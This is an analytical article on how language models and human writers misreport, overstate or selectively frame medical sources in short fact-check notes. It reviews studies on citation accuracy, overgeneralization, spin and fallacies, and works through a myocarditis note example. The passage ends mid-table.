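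The test by Vykopal and colleagues resembles note writing more closely. In the second half of 2025, they asked four chat assistants about 20 health claims that fact-checkers had debunked, wording each request six ways. The cited pages supported 89.2% of Perplexity's factual statements, 86.3% of GPT-5's, 84.6% of GPT-4o's and 77.3% of Qwen Chat's.

These scores are higher than those Onweller and colleagues report in *Cited but Not Verified*, partly because the scoring is more generous. They judge each citation separately and count any doubt as a failure, so if a sentence takes half its content from each of two sources, both citations fail. Vykopal and colleagues give their judge (Llama 3.3 70B, an older model) the five best-matching extracts from all the relevant sources together.

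A reasonable guess is that between one in ten and one in four statements in a short health note based on a few sources lack support. None of these tests used 280-character notes, and they tested only models released before summer 2026, so the current rate could be lower.

### How often medical journals do the same

People misreport medical sources too. Long before language models, F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, warned that cited sources could be "misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and occasionally even imaginary" (quoted in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*).

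The review behind the invented note, by Baethge and Jergas, gives the best estimate of how often this happens. It pooled studies that had compared about 32,000 quotations with their sources, and found that 16.9% were wrong. About half of these were major errors, where the source does not support the claim at all. In one example, the sources cited for a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome did not mention the condition. A typical minor error was writing "42 patients" when the source reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Error rates varied widely between studies, so the average is only a rough guide.

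Ten years earlier, Jergas and Baethge (2015) had put the total at 25.4% in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*. Most of the drop since then comes from a change in how they count. The newer review adjusts for papers that cite the same reference several times, because many studies report only the number of references. With that adjustment, the studies from the 2015 review give 17.0%.

In Vykopal and colleagues' test, 13.7% of GPT-5's health statements lacked support, which is close to the 16.9% error rate for medical journals. But the journal figure includes minor errors that a model judge might not flag. If most of GPT-5's unsupported statements would count as major errors, the fairer comparison is with the journals' 8.0% rate for major errors, and GPT-5 did worse.

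Notes can also repeat errors from journals. A paper's introduction or discussion often describes other people's studies, and Baethge and Jergas's figures suggest that about one in six of these descriptions contains a mistake. A note writer could avoid repeating such mistakes by finding the original study and citing that instead.

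## Overstated conclusions

An exaggeration can be harder to spot than an unsupported claim, because someone who checks the note against the paper will find the right drug, disease and direction of effect, and may look no further.

Volunteers also overstate conclusions. Wu and colleagues' test set included 634 human-written notes that raters had found Helpful, and 89 of them cited relevant sources but misreported them. Two experts read all 89 and found three recurring causes, one of which was overgeneralization.

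### Six ways a finding grows

The first two pairs below paraphrase real abstracts and the summaries that language models wrote of them. The other four are invented.

| What changes | Source | Inflated version |
|---|---|---|
| Sample to everyone | In a 26-week trial, weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes | Dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment option for blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes |
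| Association to cause | Among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor was associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes | Every additional healthy lifestyle choice lowers the risk of type 2 diabetes for these women |
| Relative to absolute risk | The vaccine cut illness by 90%, from 10 in 1,000 people to 1 in 1,000 | The vaccine saves 90% of people from falling ill |
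| Animal to human | The compound shrank tumors in mice | The compound shrinks tumors |
| Surrogate marker to illness | The drug lowered cholesterol | The drug prevents heart attacks |
| Low to high certainty | Low-certainty evidence suggests that the supplement may shorten colds | The supplement shortens colds |

Most inflated versions of a conclusion are also shorter, which makes them tempting in a note. Cutting "in mice", for example, shortens the sentence but makes a result in mice read like a result in people.

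In the vaccine example, 90% is the relative reduction. The vaccine cut the number of people who fell ill from ten in every 1,000 to one, and the other 990 would have stayed well without it. A surrogate marker is a measurement, such as cholesterol, that researchers use in place of an illness because it changes sooner. A drug can improve the marker without preventing the illness.

Treating an association as a cause is a particular risk for a fact-checker, because many false health posts make a causal claim. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026) had models judge whether such claims were true. Their accuracy ranged from 53% to 82%, and they were better at confirming true claims than at rejecting false ones, which is the more important skill for a note writer.

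According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a properly cautious answer would state that the evidence can't establish a cause, give the specific reason (for instance, that users of a drug were already sicker), and suggest a study that could settle the question. A fact-check note has room for the statement about the evidence and perhaps the reason.

Models also tend to sound more certain than they should. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier research in which models favored decisive answers over hedged ones, and another study in which their stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations.

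### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

The largest study of this problem is by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of them based on abstracts and 600 on full medical articles. The 200 abstracts came half from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. A text counted as "generalized" if its results contained at least one of three things:

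- A generic, which is a statement about a whole category with no number or "some" attached, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events".
- A result in the present tense ("the treatment is effective") instead of the past ("the treatment was effective").
- A recommendation. One abstract supported the use of the Mediterranean diet in heart patients, and a model wrote that it "should be considered" as a preferred approach.

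Two people coded every text, and a third, who didn't know which texts came from models, recoded 100 of them. Agreement was good, with kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

The table gives the number of generalized texts for the 100 medical abstracts. Of the abstracts themselves, 20 were generalized.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
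| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

The study's best-known figure is that the worst three models overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. That range comes from subtracting the 20 abstracts from these models' counts, which ran from 46 for DeepSeek to 93 for LLaMA 3.3.

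Some of the other headline figures sound more dramatic than the counts. Peters and Chin-Yee write that LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a generalized conclusion. That figure is a ratio of odds, which are the share of texts with a feature divided by the share without it, and odds climb steeply as the share nears 100%. Generalized conclusions appeared in 89 summaries and 20 abstracts, a difference of about four and a half times.

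For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries by the expert writers of *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. These did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalized. The models' summaries did, and their odds of generalizing were 4.85 times those of the human summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The ratio of the rates would be smaller. If 30% of the human summaries had generalized, for example, about 68% of the models' summaries would have done so, a little over twice the human rate.

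This is still a large gap, but *Journal Watch* is a demanding comparison. Press officers, who have more reason to promote a study, might have done worse. *ReLay* (2026) cites research in which model-written plain-language summaries matched or beat human ones on readability, informativeness and adherence to guidelines, but a summary can do well on all three and still overstate a study's conclusions.

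Adding "do not introduce any inaccuracies" to the prompt raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.9 (1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's count of such conclusions nearly doubled, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may prompt it, much as people told not to think of an elephant will think of one, but they didn't test this. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds by 76%. Better drafting instructions may also help.

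### What the coding counts

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that the study measures how far a summary departs from an abstract's wording, not whether its claims are false. Abstracts in elite medical journals are unusually restrained, while the discussion sections of the same papers often generalize much further. Readers also expect a summary to do some interpreting.

The study's numbers partly support this. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 were generalized, so if 20 of those were medical, the other 88 were among the 100 from other journals. Medical journals conventionally report results in the past tense, and a summary that switches to the present tense is counted as a generalization. One printed example, which would mislead few readers, changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a statement that bariatric surgery was associated with less cancer.

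Drift from the source matters more in a note than in a summary, because a note links to its source as proof of its claims. Almost all the drift was toward broader conclusions. Given the plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 medical abstracts and narrowed those of three.

The coding also misses some serious exaggerations. A summary that left out the mice but kept the past tense ("the compound shrank tumors") would probably pass, and so would one that mistook a relative risk for an absolute one. The 73% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of summaries that would mislead a patient, and the true share could be well below it.

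It is also unclear how far the results apply to current models. Peters and Chin-Yee ran their last tests in March 2025. When Grawitch tried their three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the models did not reliably produce the same generalizations, but he used a single paper and calls the result anecdotal. Nobody seems to have repeated the full study on models released in 2026.

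### How readers take an unqualified statement

Whether the change in wording matters depends on how people read it. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). Participants rated how credible each conclusion was and how widely it applied, the latter on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions in 50 separate runs each.

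Biomedical researchers rated generic statements about half a point narrower in scope than laypeople did, and psychologists rated them a third of a point narrower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points broader than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.53 points broader. The two models also rated them as much more credible than laypeople did, by 1.05 and 0.69 points respectively. So when a scientist writes "statins reduce cardiovascular events" with unstated limits in mind, the model that summarizes it and the person who reads the summary may both interpret it more broadly.

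High ratings are sometimes justified. Many studies support the statement about statins, so a model trained on them may be right to rate it as highly credible. It is a mistake for the model to rate a single new finding the same way.

Writing conclusions in the past tense may protect readers less than its advocates hope. Psychologists read conclusions much more narrowly when they were in the past tense. The shift was about half a point smaller among laypeople, who still read past-tense conclusions as applying widely. Writing that a drug "worked" may leave much the same impression as writing that it "works", so it would be safer to name the group or the length of the trial.

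Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues asked people and ChatGPT-5 which wording best reports a significant finding of medium size. Of the people who chose a wording, 64% preferred "this study suggests" and 6% preferred a generic, which states the finding as a general claim without a qualifier. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its runs, and in one run explained that hedging "can dilute the message".

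### From "no convincing evidence" to "does not cause"

Fact-checks usually deny a claim, and a denial can be exaggerated like any other finding. One abstract in Peters and Chin-Yee's study reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of extra heartbeat. GPT-3.5 generalized this to say that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Most readers take "significantly" to mean "by much", but statisticians use it to mean that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. A short note might drop the word and make the stronger claim that coffee does not cause extra heartbeats.

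A study can fail to find a harm because there isn't one or because the study was too small. Suppose a trial gives the sleeping pill from the earlier examples to 1,000 people and a placebo to another 1,000, and one person in each group develops the heart rhythm disorder. The relative risk is 1, and the abstract would report no significant difference. But the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from about 0.06 to 16, so the pill could still multiply the risk by ten.

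If each group instead had a million people and 1,000 cases, the relative risk would again be 1, but the interval would run only from 0.92 to 1.09. Any extra risk would be unlikely to exceed about nine cases per 100,000 users. Neither trial found evidence of harm, but only the second is good evidence of little or no harm.

The aluminum cookware note from CrowdNotes+ does not overstate its conclusion. Using four sources chosen by a volunteer, o3 wrote that there was "no convincing evidence that routine exposure to aluminum cookware causes Alzheimer's". The table compares that wording with two invented, stronger versions.

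| Wording | Closest text in the source passages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| There is no convincing evidence that aluminum cookware causes Alzheimer's | "No convincing evidence" of a connection between aluminum exposure and dementia | Faithful |
| Aluminum cookware does not cause Alzheimer's | Most experts believe that aluminum poses no threat | Turns expert opinion into fact |
| Studies have proved that aluminum cookware is safe | Studies have failed to confirm that aluminum plays a role in Alzheimer's | Turns a failure to find one harm into proof that there are none |

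The note is less accurate about who holds this view. It attributes the view to "major health organizations and research reviews", but the sources are a USA Today fact-check and pages from three nonprofit organizations. The passages, at least as Wu and colleagues print them, include no research review, so the mention of research reviews seems to be an embellishment. The passages also never mention cookware, but applying "everyday sources of aluminum" to pans is reasonable.

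A flat denial is justified when existing studies would probably have found any effect large enough to matter. That usually takes large studies with narrow confidence intervals, and preferably several that agree. The interval only accounts for chance, so an observational study must also account for other differences between the groups. The World Health Organization's early denial that COVID-19 was airborne came far too soon to meet this standard.

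A note that denies a health claim is faithful only if its source also contains that denial. A model that changes "no convincing evidence" to "does not cause" has overstated its source, even if the statement turns out to be true.

Some posts are easier to deny. A note writer can flatly state that the excess-deaths paper did not prove that vaccines killed millions of people, without establishing what caused the deaths.

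Too much caution is also an error. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark for medical records, counts how often a model turns an uncertain finding into a definite one and how often it adds doubt that the original didn't contain. If large studies have ruled out a harm, writing "no convincing evidence" understates what they found and may suggest that the question is still open.

### Exaggeration that starts in the source

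A model can report an abstract faithfully and still mislead, because the abstract may exaggerate the study. Researchers call this spin when it makes a treatment look better than the results justify. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that, in a sample of trials whose main result was not statistically significant, about 60% of abstracts contained spin.

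One example is a trial of two breast cancer drugs. The abstract described the new drug as "as effective as" the older one at delaying the disease. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly the disease progressed in the two groups, was 0.92, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14. The new drug could have slowed progression by a quarter or sped it up by a seventh, so the trial did not show that the drugs were equally effective. The version rewritten to remove the spin concludes that the new drug "was not more effective", which a model could easily turn into a general claim that the drug is no better. "The trial found no significant difference" would be safer.

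Yun and colleagues gave 22 models 30 cancer abstracts, each in a version with spin and a version without it. The models rated, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Spin raised their ratings by an average of 3.38 points. In an earlier experiment with the same abstracts, spin had raised human experts' ratings by 0.71.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified which abstracts contained spin with 97% accuracy, but spin affected the ratings of even the best detectors more than it affected the experts' ratings. This effect shrank to 1.14 points when the prompt made each model check for spin before giving its rating. The same prompt helped less in a second test, on 150 abstracts from other specialties that GPT-4o had rewritten to remove the spin.

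The spin also carried over into plain-language summaries, the task closest to writing a note. Three models grading the summaries rated the treatment 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. Yun and colleagues did not test the summaries on lay readers, and they could not tell whether the models that wrote them added spin or only repeated it.

Overstated conclusions are a problem for models that write fact-check notes, because these models often read only the abstract. The numbers in an abstract are usually a better guide to the findings than its concluding sentence, and a model that has both should check the sentence against the numbers.

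In 2014, Petroc Sumner and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* that health news was more likely to exaggerate a study when the university's press release had done so. This association doesn't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration, but reporters do rely on them. AI note writers may also rely on them. For a post about mRNA vaccines and excess deaths, o3 cited a press release, while a volunteer cited the original paper.

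Automatically comparing a press release with the abstract of the paper it describes is difficult. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) found that models had the most trouble with direct causal claims, especially when one text made a direct claim and the other an indirect one.

The press release for Peters and Chin-Yee's study also overstated its findings. The study's abstract describes model summaries as "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalizations and notes in brackets that this is an odds ratio. The press release, Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, repeats the "nearly five times" but omits that it is an odds ratio. It also says that the models produced "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, although the researchers compared wording and did not judge whether the conclusions were true. A model given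 only the press release would have no way to detect either change.

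## Selective quotation and misleading framing

When a note misleads through selective quotation or framing, every statement in it is true and matches the source. A reader who compares the two therefore can't point to a sentence that goes too far, as they could with an exaggerated note. Volunteers also write misleading notes of this kind. Wu and colleagues list selective presentation among the causes of error in the 89 Helpful human notes that misreported a relevant source.

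### True statements that mislead

Several examples come from *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (Wong, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a position paper about AI search engines. One search was about whether to get a double mastectomy for cancer. The answer accurately repeated the cited page's remark that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer's return. But it omitted the page's statement that the operation is no better at preventing cancer than less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with specific mutations. Without this context, a reader would probably conclude that the operation prevents more cancer.

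Another common omission is the base rate, which is how often something happens in the whole group. *Occurrence of Myocarditis in Patients Immunized with Different Types of COVID-19 Vaccines*, a meta-analysis, gives a pooled proportion of 34%. That figure describes the make-up of the samples in the pooled studies, and the paper warns against reading it as a risk. A post could quote the 34% accurately and still mislead readers by leaving this out. For comparison, English health records show 617 cases of myocarditis in the four weeks after a dose among 42.8 million vaccinated people, or about 14 per million.

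Cutting a sentence short can also mislead. *OpenSAFELY*, a study of vaccination in English children and adolescents, reports that all cases of myocarditis and pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart) occurred in vaccinated people. The same sentence describes these cases as rare and reports no deaths from them.

A comparison can be correct for one group and wrong for the people the post is about. Suppose the sleeping pill from the earlier examples is safe for most adults but dangerous for people over 80. If a post warns about the risk to elderly users and a note replies with the average risk for all adults, the note falsely reassures elderly readers.

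Some answers are correct for a slightly different question. Wong and colleagues searched for the most common cancer among millennials and got a list of cancers that are more common in that generation than in others, which are not necessarily the ones millennials get most often. When they asked whether antibiotics cause colon cancer, the answer began with "yes" and described a slight increase in risk, although the research had found only an association.

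A source can also have an interest that the reader can't see. A query about the dangers of transgender medical interventions in teenagers brought up a press release from the "American College of Pediatricians". The name sounds like that of a professional body, but Wong and colleagues describe the group as a socially conservative advocacy group, which the answer did not mention. A fact-check note has the same problem if it names such a group without explaining what it is.

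A single word can mislead, as when an answer about underdiagnosed diabetes described a rise from 10.3% to 11.6% as a "significant increase". The rise was significant only in the statistical sense, and giving the two percentages would have taken about as much space.

### The unstated step

A true statement can support a false conclusion only if the reader adds an assumption. Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024) use this idea in *MISSCI* to analyze false health claims. They collected fact-checks from HealthFeedback, a site that works with scientists, and selected claims that cited a real paper as proof.

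They treat each claim as the conclusion of an argument. The argument has one accurate premise, which the paper supports, and at least one fallacious premise, which usually goes unstated. If P is the accurate premise, F the set of fallacious ones and C the false claim, then:

P does not support C, but P and F together do.

"Support" here means strong evidence, since medical studies rarely prove anything in the strict logical sense.

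One claim, that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19, rested on a 2005 paper in which chloroquine, a related drug, reduced infection with a coronavirus. The paper did report that result, but the experiments used cells in a laboratory and the virus that causes SARS. To accept the claim on this evidence, a reader has to assume that a drug that works in cells will work in people, that the two viruses respond alike, and that the two drugs have the same effect.

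Glockner and colleagues sort the false premises into nine classes. The table describes five of them. The last example is invented.

| Fallacy | Unstated assumption | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | The rest of the paper doesn't matter | A claim that spike proteins from RNA vaccines damage blood vessels cites a study that concluded vaccination could protect against such damage |
| False equivalence | Two different things behave alike | The virus's spike protein hinders DNA repair, so COVID vaccines do |
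| Ambiguity | A word means the same thing throughout | "Spike protein", without specifying the virus's or the vaccine's |
| Composition | What is true of a part is true of the whole | A drug works in cell cultures, so it works in people |
| Hasty generalization | A few cases are enough | Four patients improved, so the drug works |

The finished dataset contains 184 arguments with 435 gaps between paper and claim, an average of 2.4 each. Exclusion was the most common label, partly because annotators used it when no other label fitted. They often disagreed about labels (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement), and on average each annotator found only 72.5% of the gaps in the final version of an argument.

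Readers need the detail that shows how a claim differs from its source, such as "the study tested cells, not people", more than they need the name of the fallacy. For the post that cited the excess-deaths paper, that detail is how many of the deaths came before most people could get a vaccine.

Fallacies in claims about a study are harder to identify from the paper itself than from a fact-checker's simplified summary. In *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence*, Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024) linked 114 fallacious arguments to passages from the original studies. With the same prompt, GPT-4 Turbo identified at least one annotated fallacy in 62% of the test claims when given the summaries and in 45% when given the passages. The scoring was automatic and may have missed some valid answers.

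The real passages from the misrepresented studies also made models more likely to judge the false claims true. Asked neutrally and without evidence, GPT-4 judged 3.6% of them true, compared with 27.4% when given the passages. GPT-3.5's rate rose from 1.6% to 38.9%. Some of the models had probably been trained on the published fact-checks, which would explain why they did so well without evidence. A note writer working on a new claim would not have a published fact-check to draw on.

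Telling a model to look for fallacies doesn't solve this. In preliminary tests, models that are now old reported fallacies in 85% to 99% of the false claims but also in 78% to 99% of the true ones. *MisSynth* (2025) has since used synthetic examples to improve the classification of Missci's fallacies, but a classifier designed for claims that contain a fallacy can't determine whether a claim is sound.

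### How the question shapes the answer

Wong and colleagues put 178 queries to Google's AI Overviews and to Perplexity, an AI search engine. They wrote queries that a patient might type in good faith and varied the wording to see how the answers changed. Thirty-nine queries covered 13 disputed diagnoses, such as adrenal fatigue and chronic Lyme disease, each searched once by name and twice by symptoms. The other 139 covered 28 medical procedures. For most procedures, the researchers asked once why it was safe, once why it was dangerous and three times about complications. GPT-4o classified the answers, and the researchers spot-checked its labels.

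| Measure | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis described as disputed, when the query was only its name | 100% | 100% |
| Diagnosis described as disputed, when the query asked for its symptoms | 56% | 69% |
| Overlap between the sources for "safe" and "dangerous" | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Answers about complications that gave any rates | 4% | 5% |
| Answers about complications that mentioned benefits | 6% | 10% |

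Both systems always mentioned the controversy over a diagnosis when the query was only its name, so they were able to find it. A query about symptoms presupposes that the condition exists, and many of the answers also assumed that it does.

The overlap figure is the number of pages that both answers cited, divided by the number that either cited. Two lists of seven pages with two in common would score about 0.17. Wong and colleagues did not give the overlap between two neutral wordings of the same question, which would make the figure easier to interpret, since some variation is normal. Their examples of answers that cite the same page are more convincing. One system used the same British health service page to explain why a kidney transplant is dangerous and why it is safe. It took blood clots and nerve damage from the page for the first answer, and the very low risk of getting cancer from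 the donated kidney for the second.

Neither answer misreports the page, but each includes only the facts that suit the question, so a patient who read just one answer would miss the others. Wong and colleagues' view that this harms readers is plausible, but they didn't test what patients concluded from the answers. The systems are also old, with Perplexity running a version of Llama 3.1.

In the paper, Wong and colleagues answer two objections. One is that search engines should send patients to trusted health sites instead of writing answers. They agree that a classic search engine is better than the AI answers they tested. But patients already use AI for health questions, and many lack the time or knowledge to combine several technical pages.

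The other objection is that a system should answer the question it gets. Someone who asks about complications may already know the benefits, and unrequested context can be patronizing or make the answer harder to read. Wong and colleagues reply that people tend to look for information that confirms what they believe, and that good health literacy doesn't fully prevent this. Researchers and doctors who want narrow answers have specialized tools.

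The second objection is reasonable for a search engine but much weaker for a fact-check note. People who read a note came across a post without having asked a question, and they may not know how rare a complication is or why anyone would accept the risk.

### Does a note writer face a similar pull?

Users have already flagged the post an AI note writer is given, and X requires the writer to select a reason for calling it misleading, so the task is close to a loaded question. The prompt in CrowdNotes+ calls for a note that is "specific, objective, and verifiable" and relies only on the source passages, but it has no instruction to acknowledge what the post gets right.

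Telling a model that a post is misleading probably steers it toward facts that count against the post, much as the word "dangerous" steered the search engines toward complications. This is an inference from Wong and colleagues' results, because they did not study notes. A simple direct test would be to give a model the same post and sources in every run, tell it in only half the runs that the post is misleading, and compare which facts it selects.

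Glockner and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They asked models about 100 true health claims without giving them any sources. GPT-4 called 6.7% of the claims false when asked a neutral question and 23.0% false when asked to write a fact-checking article. The rate also rose for GPT-3.5, from 6.0% to 17.3%, and for Llama 3, from 26.0% to 43.3%. It fell for Llama 2, but that model was already inaccurate under the neutral prompt, where it called 69.3% of the claims false.

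This suggests that the task of fact-checking can itself push a model toward a verdict of "false". The experiment measured verdicts, not which facts the model selected, so it doesn't show whether the same pressure produces selective notes.

A model that reads a passage from a study that a post misuses may end up believing the post, so it could be too lenient when it writes a note on a post that cites a real paper. It could also be too harsh on a post that is partly right.

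### The myocarditis note

The post about Anthony Fauci is partly right. The mRNA vaccines can cause myocarditis, and young men are at the highest risk. But the post says he "now" admits this and asks whether he should be prosecuted for lying, which misleadingly suggests that he had hidden the risk.

The CrowdNotes+ note makes three points before it calls the post misleading: Fauci acknowledged rare cases "as early as June 2021", health agencies had already warned of the risk, and myocarditis is more frequent after infection than after vaccination. The note passed all three automatic checks, but none of them tested whether a comparison applied to the people in the post.

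The date doesn't match the source. In the printed extract, the agencies issued their warning in June 2021 and Fauci discussed the risk "in the following months". The full page, Public Health Communications Collaborative's *Posts claim Fauci "finally admits" COVID-19 vaccines can cause myocarditis*, contains no earlier remark by him. *False claims that White House hid COVID-19 vaccine risks*, from the same organization, dates the public warning to 10 June, and Fauci may well have spoken about the risk that month. Wu and colleagues print only part of the other extract, so the part they cut could support the date, but that extract comes from a fact-check of remarks Fauci made in March 2020 about testing future vaccines.

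The full page also helps explain o3's comparison with infection, which is missing from the printed extract. The page describes the risk of myocarditis from COVID-19 infection as "far higher than the risk from infection", where the last word should presumably be "vaccination". The page is short enough to fit in a single source passage, so o3 probably took the comparison from there and corrected the mistake, rather than drawing on its training.

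The page is a messaging guide that advises communicators on what debunking "may emphasize", and it emphasizes reassuring facts. That is a legitimate purpose, but a model that treats the guide as a neutral summary of the evidence will copy its emphasis.

The comparison is the bigger problem. *SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination and Myocarditis in a Nordic Cohort Study* (Karlstad, Hovi and colleagues, 2022) followed 23.1 million people in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. The table combines its results with the English records and shows extra myocarditis cases per million people in the four weeks after a second vaccine dose or a positive COVID test, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

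| Group | Second Pfizer dose | Second Moderna dose | Positive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic males aged 12 and over | 7 (5 to 9) | 50 (36 to 63) | 33 (19 to 46) |
| Nordic males aged 16 to 24 | 56 (37 to 74) | 184 (91 to 277) | 14 (−1 to 29) |
| English men under 40 | – | 97 (91 to 99) | 16 (12 to 18) |
| English women under 40 | – | 7 (1 to 9) | 8 (6 to 8) |

Among Nordic males of all ages, infection carried more risk of myocarditis than the Pfizer vaccine. Among those aged 16 to 24, a second dose of either Pfizer or Moderna carried more risk than infection, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. Young men who had Pfizer first and Moderna second had the highest estimate, at 275 extra cases per million (144 to 406).

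Even the general comparison between infection and vaccination depends on the vaccine. Across all ages and both sexes in England, the rate of myocarditis rose about 12-fold after a second Moderna dose and 11-fold after infection in people not yet vaccinated. After a second Pfizer dose, it rose by about half.

In Missci's terms, the note's unstated premise is that what is true of the whole population is also true of young men. The Nordic and English figures contradict that premise.

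The estimate for infection depends on how many people with mild infections get tested. Doctors who had heard about the vaccine risk may also have looked harder for myocarditis after vaccination, but Karlstad and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the differences between vaccines, doses and age groups.

The figures also don't show that young men were better off without a vaccine. COVID-19 has other serious effects, and no myocarditis patient under 40 in the Nordic study died within 28 days of admission. *The Impact of COVID-19 Vaccination on Myocarditis Risk and Recovery*, a systematic review, found that cases after vaccination were generally mild, while cases after infection more often led to hospital treatment or death. A fact-checker could use any of this to reassure readers, but shouldn't suggest that the post is wrong about who is at risk.

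### What fits in 280 characters

The CrowdNotes+ note runs to 264 characters without its links. It spends 91 of them on the comparison with infection and another 28 on the verdict that the post is misleading. Neither shows that Fauci had spoken about the risk before. This version uses the space differently:

US agencies warned in June 2021 that mRNA vaccines might cause myocarditis, and Fauci discussed the risk in the following months, so this isn't a new admission. A Nordic study found about 1 extra case per 18,000 second Pfizer doses in males aged 16-24, and 1 per 5,400 for Moderna.

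That is 272 characters, which leaves room for three links. One could go to the page that dates the agencies' warning, another to the Nordic study, and the third, ideally, to a recording or transcript of Fauci's remarks. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023) preserves a volunteer's note on a similar claim. The note links to an NPR interview with Fauci from 27 October 2021 and repeats the general comparison with infection, but attributes it to Fauci.

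The new version corrects the claim about timing and gives the risk for the group in the post. It still leaves out facts that a careful doctor would mention.

| Omitted fact | Possible wording | Extra characters |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Most cases are mild. | 21 |
| Other harms of infection | COVID-19 has other serious risks. | 34 |
| Risk after infection in the same group | The estimate after infection was about 1 in 73,000. | 52 |
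| Uncertainty | The Moderna figure could be 1 per 3,600 to 1 per 11,000. | 57 |

Including all four would take 164 more characters. This kind of material tends to be cut to meet length limits, because a note still reads smoothly without it. CrowdNotes+ adds another risk by cutting off the end of an overlong note before the model judge rates its helpfulness, while the judge that checks for distortion reads the full text. A qualification in the last sentence could therefore help a note pass as faithful but be missing from the version that has to fit on X.

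A fact-checker can choose what to include in the note by asking which omission would most change what a reader believes about the post. The comparison with infection matters less here than it seems, because the post doesn't claim that vaccination is riskier than the disease. If the post had told young men to avoid the vaccine, the note should include the risks of infection and could leave out the history of Fauci's statements.

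Whether to mention severity is harder to decide. A reader who knows nothing about myocarditis may take "1 per 5,400" to mean 1 death per 5,400 doses. Dropping the opening sentence would make room for "Most cases are mild", but readers would then have to work out from the dates that the admission wasn't new.

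## Checking a note against its sources automatically

A program can compare a draft note with its sources before anyone reads it. CrowdNotes+ does this with three yes-or-no tests, and a note that fails one doesn't go on to the next.

### Three tests in sequence

| Test | Model judge | What the judge receives | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | GPT-4.1 | Post and source passages | Whether at least one passage helps readers evaluate the post's claim |
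| Correctness | GPT-4.1 | Note and source passages | Whether the note distorts any passage |
| Helpfulness | HealthJudge | Post and note | Whether the note is helpful by X's criteria |

The correctness test checks whether a note is faithful to its sources. Wu and colleagues prompt GPT-4.1 to decide whether the note "distorts the information in any of the provided Source snippets". The model checks each passage separately, and one distortion is enough to fail the note. They mean "distortion" to cover factual errors, exaggeration and selective framing, but the prompt doesn't define the word or give examples.

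HealthJudge is a small medical model trained on raters' verdicts. On 1,000 health notes held out from its training, its accuracy averaged 81% across Helpful and Not Helpful notes, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1.

No judge receives the post, the note and the sources together. The correctness judge isn't given the post, so it can't detect when a comparison is wrong for the people the post is about. This may be why the myocarditis note passed.

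If R, C and H equal 1 when a note passes the relevance, correctness and helpfulness tests, the probability of passing all three is:

P(R=1, C=1, H=1) = P(R=1) × P(C=1 | R=1) × P(H=1 | R=1, C=1)

The vertical bar means "given that". When o3 did its own searching on posts where the human note had reached Helpful status, the three factors were 95.7%, 98.3% and 97.8%, and their product was 92.1%.

### How faithful the notes were

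The published scores are cumulative, so the correctness score is the share of all notes that passed both the relevance and correctness checks. A low score can therefore mean poor sources, poor writing or both. Dividing the correctness score by the relevance score gives the share of notes with relevant evidence that were also faithful to it. The table shows this share for the 634 posts with a Helpful human note.

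| Writer | Relevant sources (R) | Relevant and faithful (C) | Faithful, given relevant sources (C ÷ R) |
|---|---|---|---|
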